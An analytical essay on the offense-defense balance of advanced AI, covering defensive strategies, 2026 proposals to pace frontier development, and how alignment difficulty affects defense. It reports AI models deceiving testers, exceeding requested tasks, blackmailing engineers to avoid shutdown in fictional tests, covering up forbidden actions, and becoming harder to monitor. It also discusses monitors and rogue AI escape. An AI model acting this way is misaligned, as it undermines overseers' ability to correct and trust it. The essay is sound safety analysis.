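Giving defenders early access to new AI works best where defense has the advantage once both sides have the same tools, and where repairs reach users quickly. For example, the company that makes a web browser can find a flaw and update millions of computers itself. Where attackers still have the advantage after everyone has adapted, early access only delays the damage.

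Hardening suits domains where attackers have the advantage mainly because nobody has installed known protections. Examples include cleaning the air in public buildings and requiring a second check at login. Hardening takes longer than patching software, but people can start without knowing which threat will come first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for more of this work to complement limits on AI's capabilities.

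Sometimes no good protection exists yet, but research might produce one. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" for this situation in 2023. The name is short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. Buterin wants people to speed up defensive technologies that don't give one government or company control over everyone else. That includes better air filters and software that users can check for themselves, but not a worldwide surveillance system.

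The d/acc approach makes most sense where the balance is close enough for an invention to reverse it. It does little where destruction will always be far easier than protection, or where protection would take decades. Buterin doesn't treat it as a complete answer, and in 2025 he suggested that governments might also need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

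Restricting access is most useful where attack has a large advantage and few people can yet afford the means. This may be true of some AI tools for designing pathogens. By Toner's reasoning, the restrictions will protect less each year as costs fall, so they make most sense while people are building better defenses. They also fail if they leave an easy way around them. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of AI for hacking risks reportedly don't cover open-weight models.

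Slowing AI development helps when a defense is possible but needs more time than the lag provides. It also gives alignment researchers more time to raise the safe capability ceiling. But if a domain will always favor attackers, a temporary slowdown only delays the problem.

#### When defensive work helps attackers

Most of these strategies involve making better defensive tools, but many such tools also help attackers. An AI that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal. Abdullahi raises this concern about GLM-5.3 in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

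A new tool can protect most people and still increase the total harm. Suppose criminals break into 5% of 10,000 clinics each year, or 500 clinics. A company then releases an AI that finds software flaws, and 8,000 clinics use it and become completely safe. Criminals use the same AI against the other 2,000 and break into 30% of them, or 600. Break-ins have risen by a fifth, and they would fall below the old level only if more than five-sixths of the clinics adopted the AI.

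Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more optimistic. He says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point fits organizations that can install a new defense immediately, but the 2,000 clinics are more like Papadatos's hospital.

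The objection is strong against the public release of AI that finds flaws. It is much weaker against air filters, backups and tools that install updates, which give attackers little help. Developers can also reduce the problem by giving dual-use tools to defenders first and paying to help the slowest defenders adopt them.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

Many people who build AI now doubt that defenders will have enough time at the current pace. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison,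 2026).

The statement asks for a working way to slow AI development in case people need one. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an interview quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace AI to give society "enough time" to harden around new abilities.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development. He still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build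 powerful AI first.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. The company could presumably still give defenders early access to the model during that time. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

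#### How much time a waiting period buys

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

The delay is fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the old model allows research at 80% of the speed the new one would, a 60-day wait sets research back 12 days. These losses add up over successive models. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

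The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges and depend on one group's model.

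Four extra months would be enough for one round of the 101-day software repair but not for a two-year replacement program. A slowdown could also shorten the defenders' lead over criminals. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the leading models, and a slowdown delays the leading companies' next new ability by four months. If open-weight developers keep their old schedule, they will reach that ability two months after the leading companies instead of six. They would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from the leading models, but nobody knows by how much.

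#### Objections from both sides

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher about the 14 days. It compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down a little.

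David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the opposite direction. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. He later called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping rules to suit themselves. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a cool reception outside Anthropic.

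In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei's position but draws a different conclusion. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but doesn't think Anthropic's chief executive should decide the pace, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

#### Slowing alone and slowing together

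Companies can slow down without permission, as Sacks says. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, calls one way of doing this "burning a lead". A company three months ahead can use those months for safety work without falling behind. After that, it must either speed up again or let a less careful company take the lead. A law that binds every company would remove this problem within one country, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws.

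Countries are harder to bind, but Carlsmith argues that they may have more reason to cooperate than people assume. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country may therefore prefer to go slowly as long as the other does.

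This is more like a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if they all take part, than like the prisoner's dilemma in Herd's argument. A government that assumes its rival will rush may therefore cause the race it fears. However, the percentages are invented, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway.

Carlsmith supports preparing the means to slow AI but warns of the risks. An international system strong enough to restrain everyone might concentrate power in a few hands, and a badly designed agreement might give an advantage to authoritarian governments. Chips and research ideas may also accumulate during a pause. If they did so for two years and the limits then ended suddenly, defenders might face two years' worth of new attacks within a few months. Lifting the limits in stages would give them time to respond to each new ability before the next arrived.

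## Does the balance matter more than the difficulty of alignment?

Slowing AI development gives people time to build defenses and work on alignment. If there isn't enough time for both, it helps to know which is more likely to decide whether aligned AI can protect the world, the offense-defense balance or the difficulty of alignment. Some researchers think it's the balance, because it determines how capable that AI has to be.

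The claim that the balance matters more is partly true by definition, because the required capability is whatever level defense needs, however hard alignment is. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* can therefore set the requirement at roughly the attackers' own abilities without considering alignment difficulty. But knowing the requirement doesn't help anyone who can't build an AI that meets it. A fairer test is which factor more often decides whether the safe capability ceiling reaches the required capability.

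In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre's conditions for a preemptive act don't include the difficulty of alignment either. But Tyre's alternative to such an act relies on AIs that are fairly well aligned and don't collude, and both are less likely if alignment is hard.

### How hard alignment makes defense harder

If alignment is hard, more AIs will be misaligned, and some of them may belong to the defenders. Suppose defenders have 99 units of computing power and attackers have 1. If a tenth of the defenders' AIs secretly side with the attackers, the defenders' advantage falls from 99:1 to about 8:1. Defenders who needed a 20:1 advantage would have been safe before but would now lose, even though the balance between attack and defense hadn't changed.

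The danger is greater if many AIs fail together. A commenter on Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argued that AIs will be much more alike than people are, and that if developers fail to align them, different AIs will be misaligned for the same reason. Suppose ten companies supply equal shares of the defenders' AI, and each company's AI has a 20% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that more than half of the AIs are flawed is about 0.6%. If all ten companies rely on the same method, so that either all of their AIs have the flaw or none do, the chance is 20%.

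Another commenter agreed that people underestimate this problem but expected companies' AIs to have different values, partly because of the artificial training data each company uses. An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gives this some support. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on artificial documents about how the models should behave. Models trained on different documents could adopt different values even when their alignment training was identical. However, models with different values may still have the same flaws, and companies that test their models in the same way may all miss the same problem.

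Hard alignment also increases the alignment tax, which is what developers give up to make AI safe. Suppose defense requires an AI that performs at 60 out of 100, and safety measures lower performance by 10 points. Developers then have to start with a model capable of 70. If their methods work only on models up to 65, the safe AI reaches at most 55, which is too low for defense even though 65 would have been enough.

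Part of the tax is computing power, and Barak suggests that monitoring an AI may take more of it than the AI's own work. If defenders spent a dollar on monitoring for every dollar of work, an attacker who skipped the monitoring would get twice as much work from the same budget. Barak hopes that developers will eventually be able to make AI as reliable as a task demands by spending more on safety, but says nobody knows how to do this yet.

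People will also give an AI less authority if they can't trust it. In an online comment, Barten argues that nobody will put an AI in a powerful position unless it reliably does what people want. An AI's authority can matter more than its intelligence when an attack is fast. Suppose an attack takes ten minutes to spread through a hospital's network and the hospital's AI notices it within a second. The AI can stop the attack if it is allowed to disconnect the infected computers itself, but not if it has to wait half an hour for someone's approval, however intelligent it is.

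Barten warns that if alignment research makes AI reliable enough to be given more authority, it may also make a gradual loss of human control more likely. Barten accepts that alignment could still reduce the risk of a sudden takeover, depending partly on the offense-defense balance.

### How the balance affects alignment

A balance that favors attack requires more capable AI, which is harder to keep safe, and it also makes alignment failures more dangerous. Carlsmith notes that better cybersecurity would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of its developer's computers or take over other machines. Good defenses might therefore contain a misaligned AI that could otherwise cause a catastrophe.

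If the balance favored defense enough, defenders might even get useful behavior from AIs that aren't well aligned. Tyre imagines a network of AIs that punish any member that breaks rules against destruction. An AI with goals of its own would still have a reason to support the rules if it expected to lose a fight against the others. A flaw shared by many of the AIs could undermine this arrangement by making collusion more likely.

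### Nine combinations of balance and difficulty

The table combines three balances with three levels of alignment difficulty, using invented values on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the safe capability ceiling minus the required capability.

| | Defense easier (40 required) | Even (60 required) | Attack easier (80 required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment easy (safe up to 90)** | 50 to spare | 30 to spare | 10 to spare |
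| **Alignment moderate (safe up to 70)** | 30 to spare | 10 to spare | 10 short |
| **Alignment hard (safe up to 50)** | 10 to spare | 10 short | 30 short |

Developers succeed whenever alignment is easy or defense is easier than attack, regardless of the other factor. They also succeed in the middle cell, but would fail if either factor were one step worse. In the two cells that are 10 short, improving either factor by one step is enough for success. The bottom right cell needs two steps of improvement, either both in one factor or one in each.

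The balance and the difficulty of alignment matter equally here, but only because the required capabilities and the ceilings both change in steps of 20. If the required capabilities were 20, 60 and 100, developers would always succeed where defense is easier and always fail where attack is easier, so the difficulty of alignment would matter only in the middle column. If the required capabilities stayed at 40, 60 and 80 but the ceilings were 100, 70 and 30, the balance would matter only in the middle row.

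Whether the balance matters more therefore depends mostly on whether the required capability is much more uncertain than the ceiling. The four views put the requirement anywhere from near expert level to beyond the reach of any aligned AI, but estimates of the ceiling vary greatly too. MIRI's leaders doubt that existing methods can keep very powerful AI safe at all, while Barak expects developers to learn a lot about later models from the methods that work on current ones.

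The table also wrongly treats the two factors as independent. Suppose hard alignment adds misaligned attackers, raises the alignment tax and reduces the authority given to defensive AI, and that together these effects raise the requirement by 15 points in every cell of the bottom row. Developers in that row then fail even where defense is easier, because they need 55 and can safely reach only 50. The difficulty of alignment can now change the result in every column, while the balance can change it only in the middle row.

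Suppose an advantage for attackers also lowers the ceiling by 15 points, because it makes a misbehaving AI harder to contain. Developers in the right-hand column now fail even when alignment is easy, because they need 80 and can reach only 75. Five of the nine cells fail instead of three, and the two factors again matter equally. Developers succeed only when alignment is not hard and attackers have no advantage.

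### Aligned AI in the wrong hands

Better alignment does not stop an AI that faithfully serves a criminal gang. The same problem arises under Barak's view of alignment. He thinks AI should comply with a written specification, and he accepts that someone could write one that tells it to do as much harm as possible. He relies on the rest of the world having a much larger quantity of aligned AI than that person, so his argument about this threat depends on the balance between attack and defense.

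Poor alignment can hinder human attackers. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude sometimes claimed results it hadn't achieved. A more reliable model would have helped the spies as well as Anthropic's legitimate customers.

How much alignment increases the risk of misuse depends partly on whom the AI is aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that if an AI's goals reflect the interests of everyone who matters morally, no group is left out for it to harm. They also argue that partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover without making the AI dependable enough to carry out a long criminal plan. But partial alignment could still be enough for misuse, because a very powerful AI might do catastrophic harm the first time it obeyed a bad instruction.

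The same training methods work for almost any goal. In constitutional AI, for example, an AI grades a model's answers against written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the method's developers, who admitted that it makes harmful systems easier to train. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it, but retraining it takes more access. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can change it about as freely as its developers can. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods and censorship, argues that people already use these methods to control information.

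#### The exchange between Yum and Kirk-Giannini

Two philosophers have debated whether better alignment could make the world less safe overall. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) examines language agents, in which a language model acts on goals and plans written in ordinary sentences. Their supporters argue that this makes AI easier to align, because people can state its goals in plain words and read its reasoning. Yum accepts this but replies that terrorists and hostile governments would benefit too. Readable plans might also reassure a group that would otherwise be afraid to use AI for something as dangerous as a bioweapon.

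Yum gives three reasons to think the harm would outweigh the benefits. Some harms, such as human extinction, are irreversible. Hospitals have to test a new AI before they use it, while criminals don't. And causing harm is generally easier than maintaining something good. The second and third reasons are claims about the offense-defense balance, so Yum's pessimism depends on attackers having the advantage. Yum calls this part of the argument speculative and doesn't recommend giving up language agents.

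*Is Alignment Unsafe?* is a reply to Yum by Kirk-Giannini, one of the two philosophers who had proposed language agents as a route to alignment. He agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that reducing misalignment may increase it. But he argues that Yum weighs the benefits and harms of AI in general instead of the difference alignment makes. Better surveillance and cancer detection, for example, would probably arrive whether or not anyone solved alignment.

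Kirk-Giannini also objects that Yum's list of bad outcomes omits the one that alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. Yum had described the results of misalignment as often harmless, with examples such as an AI that writes nonsensical Christmas carols. Kirk-Giannini replies that people worry about far more capable systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended. The comparison he asks for is roughly

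change in total risk = rise in misuse risk − fall in misalignment risk

The balance between attack and defense could determine whether better alignment makes people safer at all. Suppose a new method cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Where defense is easy, the method might raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 5% to 9%, so total risk falls by 6 percentage points. Where attack is easy, it might raise that chance to 25%, so total risk rises by 10 points. Kirk-Giannini's test is the right one, but neither he nor Yum estimates the numbers.

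#### Catching misuse

Companies that run their own models can reduce misuse without changing the balance elsewhere. Barak argues that detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing their requests, because a user needs only one answer but has to avoid detection every time. If a model refuses 95% of a user's requests, 100 independent attempts give that user a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. A monitor that catches only 5% of those attempts has the same chance of catching the user at least once.

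A commenter on Barak's essay thought such misuse was only a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. The commenter valued detection mainly because catching an AI scheming against its developers might persuade companies to change course. Detection also does little against people willing to wait a few months for an open-weight model, because nobody can monitor private copies of one.

### Alignment at present capability

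In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson welcomes the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

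Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. More independence would make the model's tendency to overstep more dangerous. The alignment tax in this case was the loss of OpenAI's planned October release. A company with a comfortable lead can lose one release and stay ahead, but it could lose that lead if the problem kept recurring.

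More capable models aren't always less aligned, however. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. The trouble with GPT-6.1 may therefore have come from how OpenAI trained it, and not from its capability alone.

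A drop in flags can also mislead if AI becomes harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model did better on alignment tests while its written reasoning became less useful for monitoring. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 tasks. A monitor that catches 80% of the first model's misbehavior and 40% of the second's will flag 80 tasks for the first and only 40 for the second. OpenAI's result may still reflect a real improvement, since the model also did better on tests of whether it respected security limits.

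Anthropic has a similar concern. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect what happens inside a model. The team also investigates real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

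It is also hard to predict how far alignment training will carry over to new situations. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent such behavior in older Claude models. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better and reduced its own misbehavior on the test almost to zero.

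Li and colleagues also greatly reduced this kind of misbehavior with their artificial documents. Developers can therefore sometimes raise the ceiling by teaching a model the reasons for good behavior. But Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Good results at one level of capability are therefore weak evidence about results at a much higher level.

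AI may help to improve these methods. Anthropic had Claude, working on its own, train other models to do better on public tests for deception, flattery and resistance to misuse. But the company calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show one reason why. An automated researcher that optimizes only for a test score could raise it quickly without making the model much safer in other situations.

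The ceiling in 2026 seems to depend on how closely people can check the work. A model that sometimes deceives its users can still help a software company find flaws, because engineers can reproduce each flaw and test the patch. The same model would be a poor choice for controlling a power grid's defenses without supervision. Current AI therefore looks safe enough for much of the repair work that cybersecurity needs, but it may already be near or above the ceiling for defenses that must act faster than people can supervise them.
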